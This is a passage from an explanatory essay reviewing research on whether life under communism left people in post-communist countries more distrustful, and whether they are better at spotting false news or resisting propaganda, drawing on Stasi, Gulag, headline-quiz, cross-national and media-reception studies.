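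Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs of counties. To rule out peculiarities of a single county, they used the number of informers in the rest of its district as an instrument, much as Kern and Hainmueller used television reception. They also classified people by where they lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had since moved.

On average, active informers made up 0.38 percent of a county's population, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points across counties. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of informers lowered trust in strangers, as measured in 2003 and 2008, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the middle of the national ranking to about the 46th percentile. It also made people 4.5 percentage points less likely to intend to vote and reduced monthly income by about 84 euros.

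These estimates would be wrong if something else that affects trust also changed at the district borders. Lichter and colleagues checked records from the 1920s and 1930s, before the Stasi existed, and found no clear differences within the pairs in unemployment, election turnout or support for extremist parties, which makes old differences an unlikely explanation. But Stasi offices that recruited more informers may also have tapped more telephones and arrested more people, so the result is best understood as the effect of surveillance in general. The effect lasted almost twenty years but is much too small to explain the gap in trust between Romania and Denmark.

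### Living near a former camp

Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko (2022), in *Stalin and the origins of mistrust*, looked further back, to the Gulag, the forced labor camp system that peaked under Stalin. They combined the locations of 474 camps with a 2016 survey of 16,415 people in ten former Soviet countries and Mongolia. Stalin's police made arrests everywhere, but people near a camp could see what happened to those arrested. Prisoners often worked alongside free laborers, and perhaps a third to a half of those released settled nearby.

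Among people who lived within 10 kilometers of a former camp, 16.7 percent completely distrusted other people, compared with 14.2 percent of those who lived further away. People near the camps were also 7 percentage points more likely to say that a neighbor who found their wallet was not at all likely to return it intact. According to Brookings' summary of the research, *Past political repression creates long lasting mistrust*, 73 percent of them voted, compared with 77 percent of people elsewhere.

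People near the camps had less trust in their neighbors, the police, the courts and local authorities, but no less in foreigners, people they were meeting for the first time, banks or nongovernmental organizations. Under Stalin, neighbors had informed on each other, and the police and courts had carried out the repression. Fear of freed criminals should have made people near the camps wary of strangers too. Their distrust is selective rather than generalized, even if it is decades out of date, since most of today's neighbors have never informed on anyone. The German study did find lower trust in strangers, so the two kinds of repression may have led to different habits of trust.

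The Soviet authorities did not choose camp sites at random, and nobody surveyed trust in these places before the camps opened. Nikolova and colleagues argue that the areas were unusually literate before the revolution and that literate regions of Europe tend to be more trusting. If so, the camp areas probably started out more trusting than average, and the true effect of the camps is larger than the estimate. That guess is reasonable but untested. The camps also changed who lived in these towns, and a town with many uprooted people might have been less trusting regardless of what its residents knew about repression.

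They also assigned imaginary camps to people at random 10,000 times and got a statistically significant result in 4.6 percent of the runs, about as often as expected by chance. This is evidence that the original finding isn't a fluke of the method, but it doesn't show that camp towns were otherwise like other towns.

### Distrust of vaccines

Vaccination is a useful case because it requires people to act on what officials and doctors tell them. *The institutional origins of vaccines distrust* (Costa-Font, Garcia-Hombrados and Nicińska, 2023) used a survey of 122 countries from 2018, before the COVID-19 pandemic. It estimated the effect of exposure to Soviet-style communism by comparing people born in different years, after adjusting for differences between countries and between generations within each country. People with any exposure had about 2 percent less trust in the safety and effectiveness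 of vaccines. Their trust in government fell about twice as much as their trust in neighbors.

The effect was larger for people with longer exposure, which Costa-Font and colleagues took as a sign that communism was responsible rather than the transition that followed. In any one country, however, the people who had lived longest under communism were also the oldest when it collapsed. A Bulgarian born in 1945 spent four decades under the regime and then faced the crisis of the 1990s in middle age, with a job and savings to lose. One born in 1985 had four years of communism and went through the crisis as a schoolchild. A difference in trust between them could come from their years under communism or from how they experienced the crisis.

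Pronkina, Berniell and colleagues (2021), in *The Covid-19 Curtain*, studied older Europeans in the summer of 2021 and used reunified Germany for their main test. They estimated that exposure to the East German regime lowered a person's chance of being vaccinated against COVID-19 by 8 percentage points. This effect is much larger and concerns behavior rather than opinions, but the economic shock of reunification could again explain it instead.

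Attitudes to vaccines may also reflect some people's resentment of the vaccination campaigns themselves, which communist governments made compulsory and ran along military lines. *From Confidence to Coverage*, a 2026 article on vaccination in Central and Eastern Europe, notes that childhood coverage was 95 percent or more in the late communist period, when participation was effectively compulsory. Like Havel's greengrocer, those parents were doing what the state required, so their compliance is not evidence that they trusted it.

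### The collapse after 1989

Kristen Ghodsee and Mitchell Orenstein, who teach Russian and East European studies at the University of Pennsylvania, blame the end of communism for the region's distrust. In *Why won't Eastern Europeans get vaccinated?*, published in the Irish Examiner, they write that public trust was "much higher under communism" and that the recessions after 1989, which they call the worst in modern history, destroyed it. The average post-communist country took 17 years to regain its earlier level of output.

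The surveys show a decline in trust after 1989. In Poland, the share of people who said most others could be trusted fell from 31.3 percent in 1989–92 to 24.1 percent in 2017–20. In Bulgaria it fell from 23.7 percent in the mid-1990s to 17.1 percent, and in Romania from 17.9 to 12.1 percent. Trust fell more in countries with deeper recessions and did not recover when growth returned. In Western Europe, trust rose from 1991 to 2007. Communism had already ended, so continued exposure to it can't have caused the decline.

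Much of Poland's gap in trust with Germany and Denmark probably existed when the surveys began, so the decline since then doesn't show that trust was high before 1989. Poland's loss of 7 points is about two-fifths of its present gap with Germany and a seventh of its gap with Denmark. The size of the Czech decline is uncertain. Ghodsee and Orenstein report a fall from 30.2 to 21.1 percent, but the Media Literacy Index puts the recent figure at 27.3 percent, which would reduce the fall from 9 points to 3.

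In a 2006 survey of 28 countries by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, two-thirds of respondents recalled that most people could be trusted before 1989, and only about a third said so of the present. Respondents had just been through a long recession and were recalling a time when they were at least 17 years younger. Their answers are good evidence that they felt a loss of trust, but poor evidence of what they would have told an interviewer in 1985, for the same reason that memories of private doubt are unreliable.

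Even if trust was low in 1989, communism need not have caused it, because some differences within the region are much older. Nikolova and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues (2016) of communities near the old border of the Habsburg Empire, which broke up in 1918. People on the formerly Habsburg side still trust courts and the police more than their neighbors across the border do, despite decades of communist rule on both sides.

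### How well governments perform now

The strongest support for the performance explanation remains Mishler and Rose's 2001 study of political trust, in which people's own judgment of how the economy and the government were doing best predicted their trust. This result may exaggerate the role of performance, because someone who already thinks politicians are crooks is likely to rate the economy badly too.

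Pop-Eleches and Tucker avoided that problem by using official statistics on growth, inflation and unemployment. Adding these to their calculation reduced the post-communist shortfall in party trust by about a quarter in the surveys after the early 1990s. The newness and limited freedom of the region's democracies explained about a third of the shortfall in the earliest surveys, but little of it in later ones. Adding measures of corruption didn't reduce it at all. So performance matters, but these measures leave a good part of the distrust unexplained.

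In countries that had never been communist, people trusted parties more where civil and political rights were stronger. Post-communist countries did not follow this pattern. Their shortfall in trust relative to the other countries was largest where they were freest and disappeared where they were less free. Pop-Eleches and Tucker suggest that citizens of the new democracies were disappointed by how their institutions worked compared with the freedoms they had won. People under authoritarian governments may also have been afraid to admit distrust. Nikolova and colleagues raise the same possibility to explain why people near the camps did not report significantly less trust in their president.

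Poor performance more naturally explains distrust of governments than distrust of neighbors. A government can win back some confidence by reducing unemployment, but in Ghodsee and Orenstein's figures, trust in other people does not appear to have returned with economic growth. The two kinds of trust may well have different causes, in which case a single answer to whether communism "caused distrust" would be wrong for at least one of them.

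### Where propaganda fits in

Communist governments combined propaganda with censorship, informers, arrests and shortages, so each year under communist rule exposed people to all of these at once. Studies that count years of exposure therefore can't show which of them lowered trust.

The Stasi and Gulag studies can separate the effect of repression from the effects of the rest of communist rule. The East German party directed the press and television from Berlin, so people on both sides of a district border heard much the same propaganda. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, was the same five kilometers from a camp as five hundred kilometers away. If these two studies are right, repression reduced trust among people whose exposure to propaganda hardly differed. That weakens the case for blaming propaganda, but propaganda may also have reduced trust. If it had made everyone in East Germany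 equally less trusting, comparing East Germans with each other would not show it.

To isolate the effect of propaganda, researchers would need to compare people who lived under the same police but differed in how much propaganda they heard or how easily they could check it. The closest case is the area around Dresden, which had no West German television, compared with parts of East Germany that did. But the surveys Kern and Hainmueller used date from before 1989, so they can't show whom people trusted afterward.

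These researchers also did not fully test the generalized-distrust hypothesis. They measured trust in strangers, neighbors, parties, courts, the police and doctors, but not in the news media, and they did not test whether people believed particular reports. A man living near a former camp may distrust his neighbors and still believe everything on the evening news.

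## Are people in post-communist countries better at telling true news from false?

In tests, people in post-communist countries show little sign of being better than others at telling true news from false. Russians judge headlines about as accurately as people elsewhere, or slightly less so. In a 19-country survey about the war in Ukraine, the post-communist countries had neither the best score nor the worst. People in the region differ much more in which claims they are willing to believe, which depends mostly on their politics.

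Researchers need tests because people are poor judges of their own skill. The Moscow Times' *Half of Russians Can't Tell Fake News, Real News Apart* (2019) quotes the head of VTsIOM, a state-funded pollster, as saying that one in two Russians admits to being unable to distinguish reliable information from false. Ukrainians sounded more confident. IWPR, a nonprofit that supports journalism in conflict zones, reports that 65 percent said they could tell fake news from real in a survey by Internews and the US aid agency USAID. Only 11 percent of this confident group correctly judged all three examples in the survey. If each example was a true-or-false question, random guessing would get all three right 12.5 percent of the time.

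### Headline quizzes in Russia

The largest test is Shirikov's set of four surveys, in which more than 60,000 Russians judged 74 headlines. Most took one of two online quizzes, in 2019 and 2020, which social media ads promoted as a test of how well they could spot fake news. They marked each story as true or false and learned their score at the end.

The 2020 quiz had 50 headlines. Some were politically neutral, some came from state media and praised Putin or disparaged the West, and others came from independent outlets and criticized the government. Respondents believed the true stories 55 percent of the time and the false ones 33 percent of the time. For comparison, Shirikov cites two large studies, one in the United States and one in 16 countries, where people believed 57 to 60 percent of true stories and 30 to 32 percent of false ones. The formulas for discernment (d′) and response bias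 (c) turn these percentages into the following scores:

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2020 | 55% | 33% | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Comparison studies (midpoints) | 58.5% | 31% | 0.71 | 0.14 |

This calculation is rough because it uses overall percentages instead of each person's answers, and because the studies used different headlines. But the two values of c are nearly identical, so these Russians were no more inclined to disbelieve news than people elsewhere. The gap in d′ is also smaller than it looks. Someone choosing the true story from a pair, one true and one false, would be right about 66 times in 100 with a d′ of 0.57 and about 69 times with a d′ of 0.71.

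The choice of headlines could easily account for a gap of that size. The 16-country study, which included Russia, used only headlines about COVID-19. In the 2019 Russian quiz, people believed about half of the false stories, perhaps because the first round had only five of them and many people found two of those plausible. The quizzes therefore don't show that Russians are worse than others, but they do make it hard to argue that decades of propaganda left Russians with an unusual skill. If it had, they should have done clearly better.

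The people who took the quizzes probably weren't worse judges than other Russians. Most had a college degree, whereas fewer than half of Russian adults do, and people who click on an ad for a fake-news quiz are likely to have some interest in the subject. A more varied online panel of about 2,100 people judged four of the same headlines and did worse on every one. On the hardest headline, 24 percent of the panel answered correctly, compared with 39 percent of the quiz takers. But the panel members weren't going to get a score, so they may not have tried as hard.

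Russians also did not seem to have the narrower skill of recognizing the stock themes of their own state media. Many of the quiz's headlines came from state outlets, but respondents believed propaganda stories slightly more often than other stories, and believed critical stories from independent media much less often.

People who watch a lot of state television get the most practice with propaganda, but they were less accurate than people who followed independent media. The gap was about 7 percentage points in 2020 and about 11 points in 2019. This doesn't prove that watching state television harms anyone's judgment, since less careful readers may prefer it. Using varied sources didn't help much either. People who followed both state and independent media were not especially accurate, and those who named five or more news sources were only a point or two more accurate than those who named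 fewer.

### Supporters and critics of Putin

Supporters and critics of Putin judged neutral headlines about equally well but differed on political ones. Supporters believed 41 percent of false propaganda stories, and critics believed 31 percent. Among supporters, 74 percent believed an invented headline that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife" because of same-sex marriages, while only about 15 percent believed a true report that Putin had signed a law giving himself lifetime immunity from prosecution.

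Critics had the opposite bias. They were about 16 points more likely than supporters to believe false stories that made the government look bad, and about 10 points less likely to believe true stories that made it look good. In signal detection terms, each side had a lower cutoff for believing welcome news than unwelcome news. Since most false stories in the Russian media favor the government, the critics' bias protects them more often than it misleads them.

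A shifted cutoff does not explain everything. Supporters believed 28 percent of the true stories critical of the government and between 25 and 30 percent of the false ones. They rejected such stories almost regardless of whether they were true, so their d′ for these stories was close to zero. Critics believed 48 percent of the true pro-government stories and around 30 percent of the false ones, so they could still tell the difference to some extent. Supporters may have lacked the information to judge critical stories, since about 60 percent of them got their news only from state-run media, which seldom carried such stories.

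Some respondents may have been showing loyalty instead of saying what they believed. Shirikov designed the quiz to discourage this, since people took it to learn their own score. In a follow-up survey in early 2022, he also paid bonuses for correct answers. The political bias persisted in both, which makes it more likely that people believed their answers, although a small bonus might not persuade someone to give an answer that felt disloyal.

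### When checking other sources backfires

The 2022 survey also asked people why they believed or disbelieved each of 33 messages. Many said they had heard the story elsewhere, or had searched online and found other outlets reporting it. Shirikov wrote in Russia.Post that about 80 percent of surveyed internet users relied on such confirmation. Russians who checked stories this way, as media literacy courses advise, believed false ones more often, because state outlets repeat one another, often at about the same time. Under government pressure, Yandex, the country's most popular search engine, had also dropped nearly all independent outlets from its news results, so a reader who searched for a false story found plenty of apparent confirmation and hardly any denials.

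Even a careful reader can be badly misled by treating outlets under common control as independent. Suppose a reader thinks a story is as likely to be true as false, and that each outlet is twice as likely to run a true story as a false one. Each independent report then doubles the odds that the story is true, so three reports raise them from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89 percent. But if all three outlets take instructions from the same office, their reports count as only one, and the odds should be 2:1, or about 67 percent. The reader's method is sound, but the assumption about who controls the outlets is wrong. Soviet listeners had a similar problem when a neighbor "confirmed" a story that both of them had heard on the BBC. AI-scale manipulation could create the same problem without owning a newspaper, by repeating a claim under many seemingly unconnected names.

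Relying on a source's reputation misled people in much the same way. Respondents often explained their belief in a false story by calling the state news agencies RIA Novosti and TASS "authoritative" or "reliable," and those who judged by reputation believed more pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Some trusted the agency even when they doubted the story, including one who asked, "Did TASS really publish this?"

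Headline tests may miss some real ability, because Soviet citizens who read between the lines relied on background knowledge, and isolated headlines give such readers little to work with. But when Russians described how they checked the news, their methods led them toward the falsehoods, at least when state media were spreading them.

### Nineteen countries and one war

Comparisons between countries are more convincing when everyone judges the same claims. In a survey in April and May 2022, two months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 19,037 people in 19 democracies rated ten statements about the war from "very certain it's false" to "very certain it's true." The countries included Czechia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Serbia, with about 1,000 respondents in each. Five statements favored Russia and five went against it, and each group contained both true and false claims.

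Gehle and colleagues measured discernment as the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true statement as more believable than a randomly chosen false one. The average was 0.615, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgment. Country averages ranged only from 0.560 in Greece to 0.630 in Switzerland, neither of which was ever communist, and the five post-communist countries fell between them. After adjustments for people's news habits, education and views on the war, the country they lived in accounted for about 1 percent of the remaining variation in discernment.

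Response bias varied more. In most countries, people were much more skeptical of claims that favored Russia than of claims that went against it. Response bias (c) averaged 0.66 for pro-Russia claims and 0.04 for anti-Russia claims. Serbia was the exception, with a stronger bias on anti-Russia claims. Serbs and Greeks were the least skeptical of pro-Russia claims.

Views of the war explain much of this. The survey measured these views on two scales from 1 to 7 before showing respondents the ten statements. The press freedom scores in the table are out of 100 and come from Reporters Without Borders, an organization that defends journalists.

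| | Pro-Russia views | Anti-Russia views | Press freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 3.08 | 5.06 | 83.6 |
| Hungary | 3.22 | 4.60 | 59.8 |
| Poland | 1.85 | 6.04 | 65.6 |
| Romania | 2.50 | 5.48 | 68.5 |
| Serbia | 4.31 | 3.73 | 61.5 |
| All 19 countries | 2.52 | 5.34 | 74.6 |

Poland was the most anti-Russian of the 19 countries on both scales, and Serbia was the most pro-Russian. Both had communist governments for more than four decades, but their relations with Moscow were very different. Yugoslavia, which included Serbia, broke with Stalin in 1948, while Poland remained under Soviet domination until 1989.

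A test with only false statements would make this political difference look like a difference in skill. *Justifying an Invasion* (Zilinsky, Theocharis and colleagues, 2024) used the same survey but looked only at two false Kremlin claims, that neo-Nazis control Ukraine's government and that the United States funds biological weapons research there. Most Serbs believed at least one of them, and more than 80 percent of Poles believed neither. Judged on those two claims alone, Poles look highly resilient and Serbs gullible, but three of the five pro-Russia statements in the full survey were true, for example that Ukraine had repeatedly broken a ceasefire it had agreed to. Someone who rejected everything favorable to Russia would get the two false claims right and the three true ones wrong.

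General suspicion did not protect people from believing the two claims either. Zilinsky and colleagues scored respondents on conspiracy thinking, a readiness to see secret plots behind events. On a five-point scale, people with the highest possible score rated the Kremlin's claims about 0.9 to 1.3 points more believable than otherwise similar people with the lowest. After accounting for conspiracy thinking, cynicism about politicians made a difference of only about 0.1 points.

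Gehle and colleagues found no relationship between a country's press freedom and how well its people told true from false across all ten statements. One might expect such a relationship if present institutions matter more than the communist past. They report that people in countries with a freer press were better at judging the pro-Russia statements, but the estimated effect is tiny. Going from the least free press in the survey to the freest adds 0.008 to the score, and they do not mark this as statistically significant. Press freedom was more clearly related to bias. People in countries with a freer press were more inclined to disbelieve pro-Russia claims, whether true or false. Gehle and colleagues suggest that politicians and journalists in those countries largely agreed in condemning Russia, and that the public followed their lead.

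The survey used only ten statements, and one of them was contentious. It classed "Russia is committing genocide in Ukraine" as false or unverified, yet people rated it more believable, on average, than two of the three true anti-Russia statements. A well-informed Pole who had just read about the killings in Bucha might have agreed with it and received a lower discernment score as a result. News coverage of the war was also intense everywhere that spring, which may have reduced differences that would appear on a less familiar subject. The narrow range is therefore good evidence against a large regional advantage in judging claims about this war, but weaker evidence against such an advantage in judging news in general.

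Gehle, Hameleers and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation detection in the context of the Russian invasion of Ukraine*, concluded from the same survey data that both a desire to be accurate and loyalty to a side affect people's judgments, with little variation between countries. If communist rule had taught people a distinct way of judging news, one would expect a difference between East and West.

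### Ukraine and Hungary

Ukrainians had been a main target of Russian disinformation for years before the full-scale invasion. In *Is Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Effective?*, Erlich and Garner (2023) ran two surveys in Ukraine in 2019, one online and one face to face. On average, respondents could tell true stories from pro-Kremlin disinformation, but many were unsure about various false claims. Ukrainians with partisan, ethnic or linguistic ties to Russia were more likely to believe the disinformation, whatever its subject.

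Erlich and Garner also found that Ukrainians believed false claims about the economy more readily than those about politics, history or the military. This is a little surprising, because Soviet citizens had found economic propaganda the easiest to check, by looking in the shops. But people can't check claims about the national debt or the terms of a trade agreement that way. By 2019 Ukrainians had also lived through five years of war in eastern Ukraine, so they had more personal knowledge against which to check false claims about the army.

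Hungarians have faced a different kind of pressure, from their own government's media. Faragó, Krekó and Orosz (2023), in *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, tested 991 Hungarian internet users in April 2021, when Viktor Orbán was in power. Each person rated 15 true and 15 false headlines, divided equally among pro-Orbán, anti-Orbán and neutral stories. Opposition voters were better than government voters at telling true from false on all three kinds. In Russia, by contrast, supporters and critics of Putin did equally well on neutral news.

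The Hungarian gap came more from doubting true news than from believing false news. In an analysis apparently based on the same respondents, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports that government voters rated true headlines 0.14 points less accurate than opposition voters did, and false headlines 0.09 points more accurate. Adjusting for age, education, analytic thinking and digital skills hardly changed the overall difference.

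Faragó and colleagues also gave people trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 15 and all but 8 died. Opposition voters who did well on these questions tended to believe false pro-Orbán headlines less (a correlation of −0.27). Among government voters there was practically no relationship (−0.02). Careful thinking doesn't help much if people don't apply it to news that favors their own side.

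An earlier, smaller survey of 295 Hungarians, conducted in spring 2019, points to a similar role for politics. In *The Truth Always Comes Out*, Szebeni (2024) found that a conspiracy mentality and a preference for conclusions that suit one's own side both influenced belief in disinformation. Szebeni also argues that under more authoritarian governments, trusting institutions can lead people to accept disinformation, just as distrusting them can. Under Orbán, for example, Hungary's public broadcaster was one of the outlets that carried the false stories.

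Neither the Ukrainian nor the Hungarian research compared people with a matched group in the West, so it can't show whether either public is better than average. The findings do fit the worldwide pattern that Pfänder and Altay found, in which people tell true news from false fairly well and are more likely to doubt politically unwelcome news.

### Do people who lived longer under communism do better?

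National averages mix people who spent 40 years under communism with people born after it ended. If living under communism made people better at telling true news from false, the older group should have a higher d′. Russians over 55 in 2020 were at least 26 when the Soviet Union collapsed, and they were about as accurate overall in the quizzes as younger people. They were more likely to call any story false, so they did better on false stories and worse on true ones.

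The generalized-distrust hypothesis predicts that pattern, and Soviet propaganda might have caused it. But the pattern did not appear in the more varied online panel, and it disappeared among the quiz takers when the analysis covered only the headlines the panel had judged. A lasting habit of disbelief should not depend so heavily on which headlines people see.

In Hungary, where respondents were aged 18 to 91, older people were if anything slightly worse at telling true news from false, though the difference was small enough to be chance. In the 19 countries combined, age had no clear relationship with overall discernment. Zilinsky and colleagues found that people over 65 were a little less likely than the middle-aged to believe the two Kremlin claims, but the difference faded after they adjusted for views on the war. Most people in that survey had never lived under communism, so an older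 Russian's extra doubt, even if real, may have nothing to do with the Soviet past.

Similar scores across age groups don't rule out a learned skill, because other changes that come with age could hide it. An older Hungarian might have learned a good deal from reading party newspapers but be less used to judging posts on Facebook. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare the effect of age in post-communist countries with its effect elsewhere. If 70-year-olds did worse than 30-year-olds in Denmark but just as well in Poland, something in the older Poles' experience would probably have made up the difference.

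None of these studies reports that comparison, so the people who lived longest under communist rule may still have a modest advantage. The 19-country survey recorded the ages of about 5,000 people in post-communist countries, so a first attempt at the comparison would not need new interviews. But it would be hard to separate the effect of communism from that of the turmoil of the 1990s. Comparing East and West Germans of the same age would control for some other differences, but a national sample of 1,000 Germans includes only a couple of hundred people from the East, too few to detect a small difference in skill.

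## Does propaganda persuade people who distrust the media?

Propaganda mostly persuades people who already lean its way. People hostile to a channel's politics tend to be unmoved, and some shift in the opposite direction. It is less clear whether a general distrust of public life protects anyone. Bulgarians are among the more distrustful people in Europe, yet they are unusually ready to accept the Kremlin's case for its war in Ukraine.

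Natural experiments with television reception, like the one in East Germany, give better evidence of whether propaganda persuades people who distrust the media than headline quizzes do. Quizzes can't settle the question because someone may mark a story as true and still vote the same way as before.

### NTV and the 1999 election

In December 1999 Russians elected a new parliament. State television campaigned for Unity, a party founded that autumn to support the prime minister, Vladimir Putin. NTV, a private channel that about three-quarters of the population could receive, campaigned against it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares how people voted in places with and without NTV.

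The comparison would have been misleading if NTV had built its transmitters where its sympathizers lived. But it had largely taken over the network of a Soviet educational channel, whose planners could not have had the parties of 1999 in mind. Bigger and richer places were still more likely to have a signal, so the economists adjusted for such differences and treated the remaining variation in reception as close to accidental. They also found that places that would have NTV by 1999 had not voted differently in the 1995 election, which suggests that they weren't already more hostile to the government.

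NTV had a large effect on the vote. Where people could receive it, Unity's share was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined share was 6.3 points higher, and turnout was 3.8 points lower, according to *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022). Unity won about 23 percent nationally. If the effect was the same everywhere, Unity would have won about 30 percent without NTV.

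The economists also had a survey, taken a month before the election, that recorded how people planned to vote. NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers with the same plans, so the channel seems to have changed some minds. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of places, because people who already had doubts about Unity might have turned to NTV for that reason.

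The effect was probably unusually large because few voters can have felt much loyalty to a party that was about three months old, and because NTV was the only national channel telling them to reject it. Similar research in the United States found much smaller effects. In Italy, however, where Silvio Berlusconi controlled most television, the arrival of independent digital channels had an effect about as large as NTV's. Enikolopov and colleagues cite an argument that media have more influence where one political force controls most of them.

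Unity did about nine percentage points better in places without NTV, where people had only state television's account of the campaign. These voters had lived under Soviet propaganda until eight years earlier. If that had taught them to dismiss official television out of habit, the lack of a rival channel should have made little difference.

### Russian television in Ukraine

NTV's average effect could hide people who moved in opposite directions. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *AJPS Author Summary*, looked for such differences in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Both were held within months of President Viktor Yanukovych's flight from office and Russia's annexation of Crimea, while Russian-backed separatists were fighting in the east. Russian television took Moscow's side, and a Ukrainian court had ordered cable companies to stop carrying the main Russian channels.

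Near the border, people could still pick up Russian broadcasts with an ordinary antenna if the terrain allowed it, so some settlements got a clear picture while neighboring ones got nothing. Settlements close to Russia differ from the rest of Ukraine in many ways, but neighboring settlements with and without reception are likely to be similar in language, history and trade with Russia. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared election results by precinct, then surveyed individuals about what they watched, what they thought and how they voted.

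Russian television persuaded people in areas that had previously supported pro-Russian candidates. People who already opposed Russia either did not respond or became less likely to vote for those candidates. Most voters in the region had favored pro-Russian candidates before, so the broadcasts raised the total vote for politicians opposed to the new government in Kyiv.

The same broadcasts could have had the opposite effect elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they add 10 points to the pro-Russian vote among sympathetic people and subtract 5 points among hostile ones. In a district where 70 percent are sympathetic, the pro-Russian vote rises by 5.5 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5). In a district where 30 percent are sympathetic, the vote falls by half a point. A researcher who looked only at the second district might conclude that propaganda does nothing, even though the broadcasts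 had moved the two groups 15 points further apart.

The survey showed that attitudes had changed as well as votes, which suggests that television did more than get pro-Russian sympathizers to the polls. In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas describe the resulting polarization as a danger in itself because it makes agreement harder in a divided democracy.

Trust in Russian television also varied by ethnicity and region. A survey that openDemocracy reported in June 2014 found that 30 percent of adults in Ukraine, excluding Crimea, trusted Russia's Channel One at least somewhat, compared with 66 percent of ethnic Russians and 62 percent of adults in the eastern regions of Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv. Most Ukrainians distrusted the channel, but distrust was weakest where its broadcasts were easiest to receive.

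This pattern also appears outside countries with a communist past. A study of Nazi radio in the 1930s, cited by Enikolopov and colleagues, found that antisemitic broadcasts worked where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak.

### Independent news for government supporters

If people accept propaganda because it suits their politics, they might reject independent news for the same reason. Enikolopov and colleagues tested this with TV Rain before Russia's parliamentary election of September 2016. TV Rain was by then the country's only independent television news channel. Cable companies had dropped it in 2014 under government pressure, and it survived as an online subscription service. Three days before the election, TV Rain led with two Russian corruption scandals, while state television's main evening news covered no events in Russia except a government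 conference on infrastructure.

Because TV Rain was behind a paywall, the researchers could decide at random who got it free. They chose 15 of 42 midsize cities, offered every internet user there a free month, and advertised it on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. On average, the offer had no clear effect on the vote for United Russia, the ruling party. But turnout and the United Russia vote rose in districts where the party had done well in 2011, and its vote fell slightly where it had done badly.

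They then called 1,211 people in 12 of the cities that had not received the offer, asked how they planned to vote, and gave a random selection of them a free subscription. After the election they called again. Among people who got their news from social media, the offer made those who had planned to vote for United Russia more likely to do so and the rest less likely, and the two effects canceled out.

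The offer made people who relied on traditional media less likely to vote for United Russia, even if they had planned to. This is an exception to the idea that people only absorb what suits them. They may have responded differently from social media users because those who depended on television were hearing the corruption stories for the first time, while social media users had already come across them, along with reasons to dismiss them.

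That explanation is a guess, and the experiment has other limits. People reported their own votes over the telephone, and those given a free subscription did not necessarily watch. The researchers also couldn't assign people to use social media. They adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, but others might explain the results.

### How state media win trust

Governments with a loyal majority may not need to convert anyone. In *How Propaganda Works*, Shirikov (2022) describes "affirmation propaganda," in which state media tell a ruler's supporters what they already believe. This is the best strategy when the ruler has many supporters and the opposition is too distant politically to be won over. Supporters come to trust the outlet because they conclude it is on their side, and they may then accept its claims on matters where they had no opinion.

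A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen without anyone being foolish. Suppose a reliable outlet gets each story right 90 percent of the time and an unreliable one 50 percent of the time. A supporter and a critic of the government both start out thinking a new channel has a 50 percent chance of being reliable. The channel then broadcasts five pro-government claims, each of which the supporter thinks is 90 percent likely to be true and the critic thinks is 10 percent likely.

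The supporter expects a reliable channel to make each of these claims with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. Each claim therefore multiplies the supporter's odds that the channel is reliable by 0.82 / 0.5, or 1.64. It multiplies the critic's odds by 0.18 / 0.5, or 0.36.

| | Supporter | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the channel is reliable, at first | 50% | 50% |
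| After one claim | 62% | 26% |
| After five claims | 92% | under 1% |
| Believes a new claim that seemed 50% likely | 87% | 50% |

The supporter learned nothing new from the first five claims, but they made the sixth persuasive. The critic learned to ignore the channel, but would have to think it was wrong more often than right to move away from its position, as some viewers in Ukraine did.

Shirikov tested the theory in Russia by showing people news stories and attributing each one to a randomly chosen outlet. Putin's supporters found state outlets more credible than independent ones, but critical stories attributed to state media backfired among them. The approach also worked less well on moderate supporters. The Russian headline quizzes, in which supporters and critics each favored news they welcomed, also fit the theory.

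Using surveys from many countries, Shirikov found that trust in the media is on average higher in autocracies than in democracies, and that supporters of the ruling party account for much of the difference. People in autocracies may overstate their trust out of caution. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the generalized-distrust hypothesis, which implies that people exposed to the most propaganda should trust the media least.

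Trust also seems to matter more than how much propaganda people see. *How biased media generate support for the ruling authorities* used a representative sample of Russians to study why people who had voted for the authorities in the past approved of them now. Believing biased news explained part of the link between past votes and current approval, but seeing it often did not. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because approving of the government may lead people to find the news credible.

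Writing for general readers in Russia Post, Shirikov said it is misleading to call Russians "brainwashed victims." He argued that the Kremlin's story about Ukraine succeeded because it drew on feelings many Russians already had, such as resentment over the loss of Soviet power and condescension toward other former Soviet nations.

If state media earn trust by delivering welcome news, a long war without a convincing victory should reduce that trust. Re: Russia reports that when Russia invaded in 2022, around 60 percent of Russians named television as their main source of information, and that both viewing and trust fell markedly in 2024 and 2025. But television had been losing its audience to the internet since the mid-2010s, so disappointment with the war explains at most part of the decline.

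### Do people believe it or pretend to?

Many scholars doubt that audiences believe propaganda, a view Shirikov disputes. According to this view, citizens learn to be skeptical because the official story is often too implausible to accept, and propaganda serves other purposes. It can show how strong the government is, distract or confuse people, or get them to profess opinions they don't hold. Havel's greengrocer, who displayed a slogan he didn't care about, would be typical of this audience. If this view is right, survey answers in Russia mostly reflect obedience.

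Researchers can test for pretense with a list experiment, which lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their answer, even to the interviewer. Half the respondents see a list of, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one more statement, such as "I support the war." If the averages are 2.10 and 2.63, the extra statement must account for the difference, so about 53 percent of people agree with it.

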